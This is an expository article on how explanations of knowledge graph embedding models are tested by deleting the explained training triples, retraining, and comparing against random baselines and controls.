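# Testing explanations of knowledge graph embedding models against random baselines

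## Knowledge graph embeddings and explanations made of training facts

A knowledge graph embedding model is a machine learning model that predicts missing facts in a knowledge graph, where each fact links two things by a named relation. Its predictions come without reasons, so researchers have built explainers, methods that take one prediction of a trained model and return the training facts it supposedly depends on. The common way to test an explainer is to delete those facts, retrain the model from scratch and see whether the prediction gets worse. Predictions can also get worse for reasons unrelated to the explanation, so researchers need to compare the result with what happens when they delete randomly chosen facts.

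### Triples and link prediction

Each fact in a knowledge graph is a triple of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, such as (Barack Obama, born in, Honolulu). If E is the set of entities and R the set of relations, the graph is a subset of E × R × E, the set of all triples that can be formed from them. The graph is also a network, with an arrow labelled "born in" running from Obama to Honolulu. Wikidata and DBpedia are large public examples.

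All such graphs have gaps. Rossi, Firmani and colleagues, in *Explaining Link Prediction with Kelpie*, cite an estimate that over 70% of the people in Freebase, another large graph, have no recorded birthplace and over 99% have no recorded ethnicity. Link prediction is the task of filling these gaps using the facts already in the graph. A query is a triple with one place left open, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, ?), and the answer is a list of all entities ranked by plausibility. A person who knows that Obama was born in Honolulu and that Honolulu is in the USA would rank the USA first. An embedding model has to do the same without being given a rule that connects birthplace to nationality.

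### How an embedding model scores a triple

An embedding is a vector, a list of perhaps 100 or 200 numbers, that the model learns for each entity and each relation. A scoring function turns the three vectors of a triple into a single number, and a higher number means a more plausible triple. Write **h**, **r** and **t** for the vectors of head, relation and tail. TransE treats the relation as a step from the head to the tail:

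score(h, r, t) = −‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖

A triple gets the best possible score, 0, when the head vector plus the relation vector equals the tail vector. For example, with two-dimensional vectors **h** = (1, 2) and **r** = (3, −1), the sum is (4, 1), so a tail at (4, 1) scores 0 and a tail at (4, 3) scores −2. Some authors leave out the minus sign and treat the result as a distance, so lower is better.

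DistMult multiplies the three vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products:

score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₙrₙtₙ

With the same numbers, the tail at (4, 1) scores 12 − 2 = 10 and the tail at (4, 3) scores 12 − 6 = 6. Exchanging head and tail leaves the sum unchanged, so DistMult gives (Obama, born in, Honolulu) and (Honolulu, born in, Obama) the same score. *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues, 2017) introduced a third model, ConvE. It reshapes the head and relation vectors into small grids and runs convolution filters over them, as an image recognition network would. It then projects the output back to the length of an embedding and multiplies it with the tail vector.

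All the vectors start out random, and training adjusts them. A knowledge graph contains only facts that someone took to be true, and a model trained only on those could give every triple a high score. Training therefore also uses corrupted triples, made by replacing the head or tail of a true triple with another entity and labeling the result false. For example, (Barack Obama, born in, Honolulu) might become (Barack Obama, born in, Seattle). The label is occasionally wrong, because the graph is incomplete and the corrupted triple may be a missing fact, but most random replacements produce false triples.

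A common version of the training objective uses a logistic function to convert each score to a probability p. The penalty is −log p for a true triple and −log(1 − p) for a corrupted one, and gradient descent adjusts the vectors to reduce the total. Dettmers and colleagues score each pair of head and relation against every entity in the graph at once instead of using random replacements. For each pair, they label the tails found in the training data 1 and all other entities 0.

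A training triple thus affects the model only through many small shifts in the model's vectors. The trained model has no record of which triple caused which shift.

### Rank, MRR and Hits@1

The raw score of a triple means little by itself, so evaluation uses its rank. For the query (h, r, ?) with correct tail t, the rank is 1 plus the number of entities that score higher than t. This count has an obvious defect when a query has several right answers. Suppose that the target prediction, the predicted triple under study, is (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry), and that a model gives these invented scores:

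| Candidate tail | Score | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel Prize in Physics | 8.9 | known true triple |
| Fields Medal | 7.4 | false |
| Nobel Prize in Chemistry | 7.1 | the target |
| Davy Medal | 6.5 | known true triple |
| Booker Prize | 2.0 | false |

The raw rank of the target is 3, but one of the two entities above it is also a correct answer, and the model should not be penalized for ranking it high. The filtered rank leaves out all other tails that form known true triples with this head and relation, so it is 2. The triples that the evaluation leaves out make up the filter set. Nearly all published figures use filtered ranks, and from here on "rank" means filtered rank.

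Two metrics each summarize a list of ranks as a single number. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1/rank over all target predictions. Hits@1 is the share of targets at rank 1. For example, three targets with ranks 2, 1 and 4 give an MRR of (1/2 + 1 + 1/4)/3 ≈ 0.58 and a Hits@1 of 1/3. Both metrics lie between 0 and 1, and higher values mean that the model ranks the targets better. In a test that deletes an explanation and retrains the model, a low value means that the deletion damaged the model's predictions.

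MRR is far more sensitive to changes in rank near the top of the list than further down. If the Curie triple fell from rank 2 to rank 10, the MRR in this example would drop to 0.45. If the triple at rank 1 fell by just one place instead, the MRR would drop further, to about 0.42. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues, 2025) criticises the use of MRR to judge explainers for this reason, and proposes reporting the average change in rank as well. However, a single large fall can dominate that average. In the paper's experiment, one explainer's average came mostly from one triple that fell a long way, while nearly all the others kept their rank. A simpler remedy, which the paper also discusses, is to pick only targets with the same starting rank. Most experimenters pick targets at rank 1. MRR and Hits@1 then both start at 1, and Hits@1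 after the deletion is the share of targets that stayed in first place.

### Why explanations consist of triples

General methods for explaining machine learning models, such as LIME and SHAP, divide a model's output among the parts of its input. This works fairly well when those parts mean something to a reader, like the words of a sentence or the entries on a loan application. An embedding model's scoring function takes three vectors as input, so the parts are coordinates. In *From Latent to Lucid*, Wehner, Iliopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue that assigning relevance to these coordinates gives minimal insight into why the model made a prediction.

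DistMult supports their claim. Its score is a sum with one term per coordinate, so a full breakdown requires no extra computation. In the example above, the first coordinate contributed 12 and the second −2. But nobody can say what the first coordinate stands for. Shuffling the coordinates of every vector in the model in the same way would leave all the scores unchanged.

By contrast, a reader can understand the training triples. Rossi and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The explanation is two training triples, one about his birth in Honolulu and one about his presidency. If the model would no longer predict the USA when trained without them, the reader learns something about where the prediction came from.

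The direct way to find such triples is to delete each candidate set in turn and retrain the model each time. This takes too much computation on any graph of realistic size, so every practical explainer uses a shortcut. With 20 candidate triples and explanations of up to four triples, for example, explaining one prediction would take 6,195 training runs, one for each possible set.

### How five explainers choose their triples

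*Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications* (Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh, 2019) introduced CRIAGE, which considers only training triples with the same tail as the target prediction. It uses a first-order Taylor approximation to estimate how much the target's score would change if the model had trained without each of these triples, and it returns the triple with the largest effect. To reduce computation, it assumes that only the tail's vector would change. The formula fits models that multiply vectors, such as DistMult and ConvE, but how to extend it to TransE is unclear.

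*Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) introduced Data Poisoning, which was originally a method for sabotaging models. Its direct form shifts the head's vector a small step in the direction that lowers the target's score fastest. It then scores the head's training triples before and after the shift, and picks those whose original score most exceeds a weighted version of the new one.

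Kelpie, by Rossi and colleagues, comes closest to retraining the model. It first selects the training triples that contain the head and whose other entity is nearest to the target's tail in the graph. It then trains a substitute vector for the head, called a "mimic", without the candidate triples and with the rest of the model frozen, and measures how much the prediction worsens. It tests single triples first, then combinations, until the estimated effect passes a threshold or a stopping rule ends the search.

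The AnyBURL Explainer finds explanations without using the embedding model. *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt, 2022) applies a program that learns logical rules from the training graph, each with a confidence equal to the share of its predictions that are correct. The explainer takes the most confident rule that yields the target and returns the training triples that satisfy the rule's conditions. For the prediction that the voice actor Miyuki Sawashiro has Japanese nationality, the rule is that people have the nationality of the country where their birthplace is (confidence 0.76), and the explanation is that she was born in Tokyo and that Tokyo is in Japan.

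KGEPrisma, the explainer of Wehner and colleagues, relies on the tendency of embedding models to give similar vectors to entities with similar surroundings in the graph. It works in five steps:

1. It finds the training triples whose embeddings lie nearest to that of the target prediction (40 of them in the published experiments).
2. From these neighbours it keeps the pairs of entities that the target's relation links in the training graph, and makes a negative pair for each by replacing one entity at random.
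3. It collects the short paths that start or end at either entity of a pair, and replaces the entities on them with their classes. The result is a set of clauses, such as "the head knows a person who works with the tail", and the method counts how often each one occurs.
4. It fits a surrogate model, a simpler model that separates the positive pairs from the negative ones by their clause counts, and ranks the clauses by their importance to that separation. The surrogate comes in three variants, MDI, K-Lasso and HSIC-Lasso.
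5. It grounds the top clauses, which means putting actual entities back in place of the classes. If the target is (Alice, knows, Bob), the clause above might become (Alice, knows, Tom) and (Tom, works with, Bob), and these triples are the explanation.

CRIAGE and Kelpie estimate what a deletion would do, and Data Poisoning uses a gradient as a rough stand-in for such an estimate. The AnyBURL Explainer and KGEPrisma look for regularities in the graph and presume that the model depends on them. The methods also differ in where they may look and in how much they return:

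| Explainer | Where it looks for triples | Triples per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CRIAGE | triples with the target's tail as their tail | 1 |
| Data Poisoning (direct form) | triples with the target's head as their head | fixed in advance, 1 or more |
| Kelpie | triples that contain the target's head | 1 to 4 |
| AnyBURL Explainer | triples that satisfy a short rule for the target | 1 or 2 |
| KGEPrisma | paths of up to 3 steps from the target's head or tail | varies with the clauses |

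### Three benchmark graphs

Most experiments on these explainers use small extracts from larger graphs. The table lists three that recur, with the sizes that Wehner and colleagues report. The totals include training, validation and test data, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Graph | Content | Triples | Entities | Relations | Triples per entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237 | films, places, people and the like, from Freebase | 310,079 | 14,505 | 237 | 21 |
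| WN18RR | relations between word meanings, from the dictionary database WordNet | 93,003 | 40,943 | 11 | 2.3 |
| Kinship | family ties in the Alyawarra tribe of Australia | 10,686 | 104 | 26 | 103 |

Dataset sizes vary a little between papers. Lonardi and colleagues report 310,116 triples and 14,541 entities for FB15k-237, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues use a smaller version of the Kinship graph with 4,006 training triples.

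FB15k-237 and WN18RR are corrected versions of two older benchmarks, FB15k and WN18, in which many test triples were reversals of training triples. For example, the test set would list one word as a hyponym of another, and the training set would list the second as a hypernym of the first. Dettmers and colleagues showed that a simple rule for reversing triples matched the best models of the time on both older benchmarks, and they built WN18RR to remove this flaw from WN18. Kinship still has many inverse relations. Wehner and colleagues therefore consider it a poor measure of a model's quality, but a useful check on explainers, since the triple an explainer should find is often the inverse of the target.

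The repair of WN18RR was incomplete. Betz and colleagues found that many of the targets in their experiments still had a reversed copy in the training data, because the relation between derived word forms holds in both directions. For example, "breakable" is listed as a related form of "break", and the reverse is listed too. WN18RR has so few triples per entity that deleting one can remove most of the evidence for such a target. FB15k-237 is much denser, and its facts tend to support one another. The graph also records that Sawashiro is a Japanese voice actor and that she lives in Tokyo, so a model trained without her birthplace can still use these two facts to predict her nationality.

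## What makes an explanation faithful to the model

An explanation is faithful to a model if the model's prediction depends on the triples in the explanation, meaning that the model would have made a worse prediction if it had been trained without them. For example, one explanation for Miyuki Sawashiro's predicted nationality is that she was born in Tokyo. This explanation is faithful if a model trained without her birthplace would rank Japan lower, and unfaithful otherwise, regardless of whether people born in Tokyo are usually Japanese.

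Research on language models defines faithfulness slightly differently. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. A language model takes text as input, so an experimenter can remove words and run the same model again. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes such a test, in which a larger drop in the model's confidence counts as greater faithfulness. An embedding model computes its predictions from vectors alone, so a training triple can be a cause of a prediction without being a step in its computation.

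Researchers cannot observe such causes directly, so they rely on indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree, so how to validate faithfulness remains an open problem. A method's design does not establish that its explanations are faithful either. KGEPrisma searches for nearby training triples, starting from the model's own vectors, and Wehner and colleagues claim that this search guarantees that its explanations reflect the model's internal mechanics. However, the search does not show whether the prediction would suffer without the triples it returns.

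### Four properties that are easily confused with faithfulness

**Plausibility** is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Synergistic Path-Based Explanations for Knowledge Graph Completion* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured it for KGExplainer, an explainer that returns connected paths between the head and tail of the target. Students and professors looked at 20 predicted family relationships, each with explanations from four explainers, and picked the best account of why the model made the prediction. KGExplainer won 65 of the 78 votes. The voters saw only the graph and the explanations, and had no evidence about what the model would do without the triples in each explanation, so their votes measure which explanation people find most convincing.

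An explanation can also be implausible and faithful. On YAGO3-10, a graph of general facts, Rossi and colleagues found that Kelpie generally explained a person's predicted birthplace by the football team the person played for. A person's team is poor evidence of their birthplace in the real world, but footballers in that graph were born in their team's city unusually often, and other personal data are scarce, so a model could well have picked up the pattern. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites a definition by Camburu that also separates plausibility from faithfulness, since a correct argument for the answer may have nothing to do with how the model reached it.

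**Agreement with a surrogate** is the degree to which a simpler model, the surrogate, reproduces the original model's outputs. In *Effects of Locality and Rule Language on Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Galárraga (2023) used each embedding model's scores to label triples true or false, mined logical rules that predict these labels, and trained a logistic regression surrogate with the rules as inputs. He measured agreement with ROC-AUC, the probability that the surrogate scores a triple labeled true higher than one labeled false, and MRR, which measures how well the surrogate ranks candidate heads or tails.

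ComplEx is a relative of DistMult that can distinguish head from tail. Its surrogate on FB15k-237 reached a ROC-AUC of 0.71 with general rules and 0.93 with rules that could name particular entities. The general rules scored an MRR of 0.97 on tails but only 0.13 on heads, so even the surrogate's agreement with the model depends heavily on the task.

A rule can agree well with a model's predictions without identifying what those predictions depend on. One of the rules mined for TransE gives everyone born in Chicago US nationality. Suppose the model actually predicted US nationality from people's film credits. The rule would still match its predictions for everyone from Chicago with such credits, even if the birthplace triples had no influence. Galárraga himself writes that such rules do not shed light on causality. Daruna, Das and Chernova (2022), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Embedding*,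 used decision trees to explain a household robot's beliefs, and call agreement with the embedding model a "proxy measure" of whether the trees explain its reasoning.

The preprint of *KGExplainer* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports **predictive performance**, which is how often a model gets the right answer, under the heading of faithfulness. KGExplainer trains a graph neural network to copy the embedding model (distillation), and the preprint compares the two models' Hits@1, the share of test answers each ranks first. On WN18, this was 9.45% for DistMult and 16.65% for its copy. The published version suggests that copies sometimes do better because distillation removes noise. That may be so, but for at least 7.2% of the test answers the copy is right where DistMult is wrong, and a faithful copy would repeat DistMult's mistakes.

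Even a copy that scores the same as the original model may not be faithful to it. RotatE, another embedding model, scored 29.38% on the same graph and its copy scored 29.47%, but two models could reach these figures without sharing a single correct answer. This matters because KGExplainer evaluates explanations by feeding them to the copy, so its results apply to the original model only as far as the copy behaves like it. *Query Embedding on Hyper-relational Knowledge Graphs* (2021) uses "faithfulness" in another sense, to mean answering queries from the training set correctly.

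**Logical faithfulness** concerns the order in which a model ranks statements. Mashkova and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion*, study knowledge bases that contain general axioms as well as individual facts. Given the axioms, a new statement is entailed, contradictory or undetermined. They define four criteria, each stricter than the one before:

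1. Every entailed statement scores above every contradictory one.
2. No contradictory statement scores as high as any entailed or undetermined one.
3. Undetermined statements score strictly between the contradictory and the entailed ones.
4. Scores also follow the share of the knowledge base's possible models in which a statement holds. (A model in this sense is an assignment of facts that satisfies all the axioms.)

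None of the seven embedding models they tested met all four. Their paper distinguishes this sense of "faithful" from the one used in research on explanations, and the two are independent. If a model ranks a logically impossible statement first, an explanation that names the training triples responsible for the error is still faithful in the second sense.

### Necessary and sufficient explanations

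A prediction can depend on an explanation in two ways. It may fail without these triples, or these triples may be enough to produce it. Lonardi and colleagues give a definition for each. Write G for the training triples, X for an explanation, and rank(G) for the target's rank after training on G. A *necessary explanation* is the smallest non-empty set X of training triples that, when one deletes it and retrains the model on the rest, worsens the target's rank the most. The effect to maximise is

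rank(G without X) − rank(G)

The smallest explanation may not be the one that changes the target's rank the most. Suppose deleting one triple moves the target from rank 1 to 16, and deleting a pair of triples moves it to 31. Lonardi and colleagues count both explanations as optimal, because they consider one explanation better than another only if it is at least as short and at least as effective, and strictly better in one of these respects.

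Rossi and colleagues use a stricter definition for Kelpie. They define a necessary explanation as the smallest set of training triples, all of them containing the target's head, whose removal puts some other tail in first place. This turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no condition.

Lonardi and colleagues define a *sufficient explanation* as the smallest non-empty set X such that training on X alone changes the target's rank the least. In practice this experiment fails for embedding models. Suppose the target is (Barack Obama, nationality, USA), and X consists of two triples, which state that he was born in Honolulu and that Honolulu is in the USA. A model trained only on X has no example of the relation "nationality", so that relation's vector stays at its random starting value and the ranking of countries is arbitrary. The model also has no data on other people, whose birthplaces and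 nationalities could have taught it the connection between the two. The experiment would fail however well X was chosen, because two triples are not enough to train a model.

KGExplainer's graph neural network is one way around this, because it can take a small subgraph as its input. Lonardi and colleagues describe a version that keeps most vectors fixed at their values from training on the whole graph and retrains only those near the target. They point out that this contaminates the experiment because the fixed vectors still carry information from triples outside X.

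Kelpie uses a different proxy for sufficiency. It takes ten random entities for which the model does not already predict the target's tail and copies the explanation's triples to each, replacing the original head with the new entity. The experimenter retrains the model to see whether the tail ranks higher. For example, if adding (Édith Piaf, president of, USA) makes the model predict that Piaf was American, then the presidency was sufficient for the same prediction about Obama. With ComplEx, these transfers put the target's tail first for 83% of the new entities on WN18RR and for 38% on FB15k-237.

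Transfer differs from strict sufficiency because the rest of the graph stays in place. A new entity also keeps its own triples, which may support another answer, as Piaf's birth in Paris would support France. Lonardi and colleagues add that ten entities are less than 0.1% of those in FB15k-237, and that transfer misses explanations that are paths. In their example, a model predicts that Paris is a city in Europe because Paris is in Île-de-France, which is in France, which is in Europe. The three triples together are the sufficient explanation, but the method can return only the first, because the other two don't contain Paris.

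### The argument behind removal tests

Sufficiency is this hard to test directly, so most experiments test necessity. The reasoning behind them runs as follows:

1. According to the explainer, the target prediction relied on the triples in X.
2. If it did, a model trained without X should rank the target lower.
3. Therefore the size of the drop after retraining measures how much the prediction relied on X.

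A drop after deleting X does not by itself show that the prediction relied on X, because other things could also cause a drop, such as losing any triples from a sparse part of the graph. The argument also needs the premise that deleting X should make no difference if the prediction did not rely on it. Random deletions and the no-removal control check this premise.

The size of the drop in rank is also an imperfect measure of reliance. Suppose the target scores 9 and the runner-up 5, and deleting X lowers the target's score to 6. The target loses three quarters of its lead but stays at rank 1. Had the runner-up scored 7, the same loss would have cost the target first place. Changes in rank therefore understate reliance for confident predictions. Comparing scores before and after deletion would help, though retraining can also shift the whole scale of a model's scores.

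The other premises run into trouble in three kinds of case.

### Redundant evidence

Suppose that a model can infer Obama's nationality from either his birthplace or his presidency. The results of deletion might then look like this:

| Triples deleted | Is the USA still ranked first? |
|---|---|
| none | yes |
| his birth in Honolulu | yes |
| his presidency of the USA | yes |
| both | no |

An explainer that returned only the birthplace or only the presidency would fail the test, even though each triple supports the prediction. An irrelevant triple would give the same result.

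Published results fit this pattern, although they do not prove it. Lonardi and colleagues tested explanations of 50 top-ranked predictions by ComplEx on FB15k-237. After they removed CRIAGE's single-triple explanations, 96% of the predictions still ranked first. With Kelpie, the figure was 78% for explanations of one triple and 72% for explanations averaging nearly four, a difference of three predictions. Either most of these predictions had more support than four triples could cover, or the explainers often chose the wrong triples, but the test alone does not show which.

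The best reply is that the claim being tested should be about sets of triples. In the example above, the two triples together are the necessary explanation, and deleting both has the expected effect. This is why Kelpie searches for combinations. Rossi and colleagues argue that a necessary explanation has to cover all the facts that support a prediction, while a sufficient one may need only one or two. With ComplEx on WN18RR, Kelpie's necessary explanations averaged 3.16 triples and its sufficient ones exactly 1. On FB15k-237, however, the sufficient explanations were longer for TransE and ConvE, although Rossi and colleagues say that necessary ones tend to be longer throughout.

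Transfer also helps with redundancy. If the presidency alone makes the model predict that Piaf is American, it has some influence of its own, even though deleting it from Obama's record changes nothing. Neither remedy helps when a removal test is applied to an explainer limited to one triple. An unchanged rank then shows only that the model can do without the triple, which doesn't prove that the triple played no part.

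### Predictions with no supporting triples

The argument also assumes that supporting triples exist. A self-loop such as (Acme, owns, Acme), where the head and tail are the same entity, might enter the training data through a clerical error, with nothing else in the graph making it likely. Training would raise its score directly, so the model would in effect memorise it. Deleting any other triple about Acme would leave the prediction in place, so every explanation made of such triples would fail the test.

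This is arguably the correct result. The prediction depends on the self-loop itself, as deleting that triple would show. The explanation "the model predicts this because it was in the training data" is faithful, if not very informative. Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing targets that the model was not trained on, as Rossi et al. and Lonardi et al. did.

Some self-loops cause trouble even when they are absent from the training data. In TransE the score of a self-loop is

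−‖**h** + **r** − **h**‖ = −‖**r**‖

The entity's vector cancels out of the score for a self-loop, leaving only the relation's vector. For a relation that holds in both directions, such as the one between derived word forms in WN18RR, training pushes the vectors towards both **h** + **r** = **t** and **t** + **r** = **h**. Adding these equations gives 2**r** = 0, so the relation's vector moves towards zero and every self-loop with that relation gets a nearly perfect score. A model of this kind could predict that "break" is a derived form of "break" regardless of what the graph contains about the word.

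The prediction still depends on the many training triples that made the relation's vector short. Deleting all of them would probably change the prediction, but deleting any four would not, so no short explanation is faithful. An explainer should be able to return nothing in such a case, but the definition by Lonardi and colleagues requires a non-empty set, and Kelpie returns the best candidate it has found even when none reaches its threshold.

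### The trained model and the training procedure

The most basic objection is that retraining produces a different model. An explainer describes one set of vectors, but the test discards them and trains new ones, usually from another random start. When either of two facts is enough to support a prediction, one trained model might rely on Obama's birthplace and the next on his presidency. An explanation that names the birthplace could be right about the first model and fail a test on the second.

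Repeating the test many times would not remove this difficulty. It would give a good estimate of

average rank after training on G without X − average rank after training on G

where both averages run over random seeds. That quantity describes the training procedure, and the model that the explainer examined does not appear in it.

One reply is that a prediction can depend on a triple X only through training, because deleting X from the graph afterward changes none of the model's scores. To claim that a finished model depends on X is therefore to claim something about what training would have produced without it. This reply is strong, but it doesn't specify which training run without X to compare with the original. The closest match would be a repeat of the original run with the same random seed. Even then, deleting X can change how the remaining triples are batched and which corrupted triples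 the model trains on, so the two runs may soon differ in more than X.

Other methods stay closer to the original vectors. Kelpie's mimics retrain only the head's vector, and CRIAGE estimates how the tail's vector would shift. Both leave out indirect effects. For example, deleting the fact that Tokyo is in Japan would change Tokyo's vector, which in turn affects Sawashiro's, but a mimic of Sawashiro omits this effect because everything else is frozen.

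The two kinds of evidence can be compared, since Kelpie chooses its explanations with the frozen model and experimenters then test them by full retraining. If retrained models relied on quite different triples, removing the ones Kelpie chose should have little effect. Rossi and colleagues found that, with ComplEx, removing them lowered Hits@1 by 0.98 on WN18RR and by 0.59 on FB15k-237. On WN18RR, a sparse graph drawn from WordNet, the explanations evidently carried over from one model to the next. The case is weaker for FB15k-237, because Lonardi and colleagues measured a fall of only 0.28 with the same explainer and type of model, and because some of the targets might have lost first place even after retraining on the full data.

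## Testing an explanation by removing it and retraining the model

Experimenters agree on the outline of removal tests but not on the details. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025) write in *GRainsaCK* that no standard evaluation protocol exists. They offer a software library that runs every explainer through the same steps, from training the model to scoring the explanations.

Wehner and colleagues used the following protocol to compare KGEPrisma with other explainers:

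1. Train the embedding model on the full training set.
2. As targets, pick 30 triples from the validation set that the model ranks first.
3. Run the explainer on each target.
4. Delete every triple in all 30 explanations from the training set at once.
5. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining triples.
6. Rank the 30 targets again with the original filter set, and calculate MRR and Hits@1.

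They report averages over ten runs. The closer the two values are to 0, the more faithful they take the explanations to be.

### The reasons for each step

The targets come from the validation set so that the model cannot have memorised them. The test set works equally well, and other researchers use it.

Choosing only targets that the model ranks first gives them all the same starting point, but it makes the sample unusual. In the experiment by Lonardi and colleagues, ComplEx ranked only 23% of the FB15k-237 test triples first, so their results describe the model's most successful predictions. Betz and colleagues required each target to rank first in both directions, as the tail for its head and as the head for its tail, and they attribute the many reversed copies of their WN18RR targets to this requirement. Some targets also reach rank 1 partly by luck and drop in rank when the model is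 retrained with another seed, so the test needs a control that retrains the model without removing anything.

Wehner and colleagues deleted whole explanations, whereas Betz and colleagues deleted one triple per target. When the AnyBURL Explainer returned two triples, such as Sawashiro's birth in Tokyo and Tokyo's location in Japan, Betz and colleagues picked one at random. Either deletion breaks the chain from Sawashiro to Japan, but deleting Tokyo's location weakens the evidence for everyone born there, while deleting her birthplace mainly affects her. Deletions based on the same explainer can therefore do more damage under one protocol than under the other.

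The experimenter has to retrain the model from scratch, because continuing to train the old model on the reduced data would leave some influence of the deleted triples in its vectors. The explanation would then seem less important than it is.

The three experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Targets | Source of the targets | Triples deleted per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betz and colleagues | 100 | test set | 1 |
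| Lonardi and colleagues | 50 | test set | 1 to 4 |
| Wehner and colleagues | 30 | validation set | the whole explanation |

### Deleting all the explanations together

All three experiments delete the triples for every target at once and retrain the model on what is left, which takes much less computation than testing each target separately. Wehner and colleagues compared six explainers (counting the three variants of KGEPrisma separately), two random baselines and the no-removal control on three models and three graphs, with ten runs each. If each combination needs one retrained model per run, the total is 810 retrained models. Testing the 30 targets one by one would have taken 21,690.

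When the explanations of several targets are deleted together, removing one target's explanation may damage another target's prediction. Suppose that the targets include the nationality of Sawashiro and that of a second person born in Tokyo. If the explainer selects Tokyo's location for Sawashiro and something irrelevant for the other person, both predictions may fall, and the irrelevant explanation will be wrongly credited with the damage to the second prediction. Similarly, a prediction with two independent sources of support might survive the loss of the triple in its own explanation, but not if another target's explanation includes the second source.

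Betz and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that such interactions are rare or absent when the set of targets is small. Whether this is true depends on the graph. Thirty targets have 60 places for entities. Filling them at random from the 14,505 entities of FB15k-237 would cover about 0.4% of the graph's entities, so overlap should be uncommon, except around entities like the USA that occur in many triples. On Kinship, the same 60 places would cover about 46 of the 104 people, and almost any deletion touches someone who appears in a target.

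Such interactions mostly add damage, so they make explanations look more faithful than they are. They also affect a random baseline deleted in the same way, so comparing against it removes part of the bias. Experimenters could measure the remaining bias by testing a few targets individually and comparing the results with those from joint deletion.

### The same test in image classification

An older version of the test comes from research on image classifiers. An attribution method scores each pixel in an image by its importance to the classifier's decision. One way to check the scores is to blank out the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the classifier still gets the answer right. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that the classifier may fail only because it was not trained on images like these.

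They demonstrated this by blanking out a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new classifier trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original fall therefore came from the images being unlike those the first classifier was trained on, rather than from lost information.

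Their benchmark, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), works like this:

1. The attribution method ranks the pixels of every image in the training and test sets.
2. The experimenter replaces the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and repeats this at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. At each level, five new networks train from a random start on the altered images. The lower their accuracy on the altered test images, the better the method has found the informative pixels.

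Hooker and colleagues added two controls that don't use the classifier. One ranks the pixels at random, and the other ranks them with a Sobel filter, which detects the edges in an image.

Three widely used attribution methods (Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) failed to beat the random ranking on any of the three image collections, and they fell furthest behind at 90% removal. All three had seemed to work without retraining. SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image, also lost to the random ranking, but two similar methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, beat the random ranking by a wide margin. So a method can calculate its scores from the classifier's own weights and still do worse than guessing, and detecting this requires the random control.

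Retraining has a different purpose in the two fields. In ROAR, it lets the classifier adapt to altered images. A knowledge graph embedding model has no comparable input to alter, so deleting triples from its training data has no effect unless the model is retrained.

ROAR also removes different fractions of the features, which helps reveal redundancy. Hooker and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and used the worst possible ranking, which removed the uninformative features first. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. Redundant features should produce a similar pattern, with accuracy dropping suddenly once the last of them is removed. Tests of embedding explainers usually delete one explanation of one size, which gives only one point on the curve of accuracy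 against the amount removed.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) later found that ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed area. It compared two random baselines, which use no information about the network, on photographs of birds. The retrained network reached an accuracy of 62% when 90% of the pixels were removed at scattered positions, but only 5% when a single random rectangle of the same total size was removed. This is probably because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but cannot infer a whole bird that has been removed.

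Song and colleagues then blurred the importance maps from existing methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. They tested only images and warn that graphs may behave differently. Still, triples scattered over a whole graph and triples clustered around one prediction could differ in the same way, so calling a baseline "random" does not fully describe it.

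### An error in the filter set

In *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Betz and colleagues found that an earlier protocol, which Bhardwaj and colleagues had used in 2021, produced most of its apparent damage through the way it calculated ranks. The earlier protocol chose its targets with the full filter set. Before ranking them again, it made two changes:

- It took the deleted training triples out of the filter set.
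- It took out all the test triples that were not targets.

The example of Marie Curie's prizes shows the effect of the first change. Her chemistry prize, the target, had rank 2 only because the filter set contained her physics prize, which scored higher. Suppose the explainer names the triple about the physics prize, and the experimenter deletes it from the training data and the filter set. The target now has rank 3, even if nobody retrains the model and no score changes. The second change has the same effect for any correct answer in the test set that scores above the target.

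Betz and colleagues measured the combined effect for ComplEx on FB15k-237. They selected the triples to delete and reduced the filter set accordingly, but kept the original model:

| Model | Filter set | MRR | Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | full | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| original | reduced | 0.756 | 0.605 |
| retrained after the deletions | reduced | 0.619 | 0.475 |

The whole procedure lowered the MRR by 0.381, but 0.244 of that drop (64%) occurred before any retraining, as did 75% of the drop in Hits@1. The remaining 0.137 drop in MRR includes whatever effect retraining on the unchanged data would have had, so it is not all due to the deletions.

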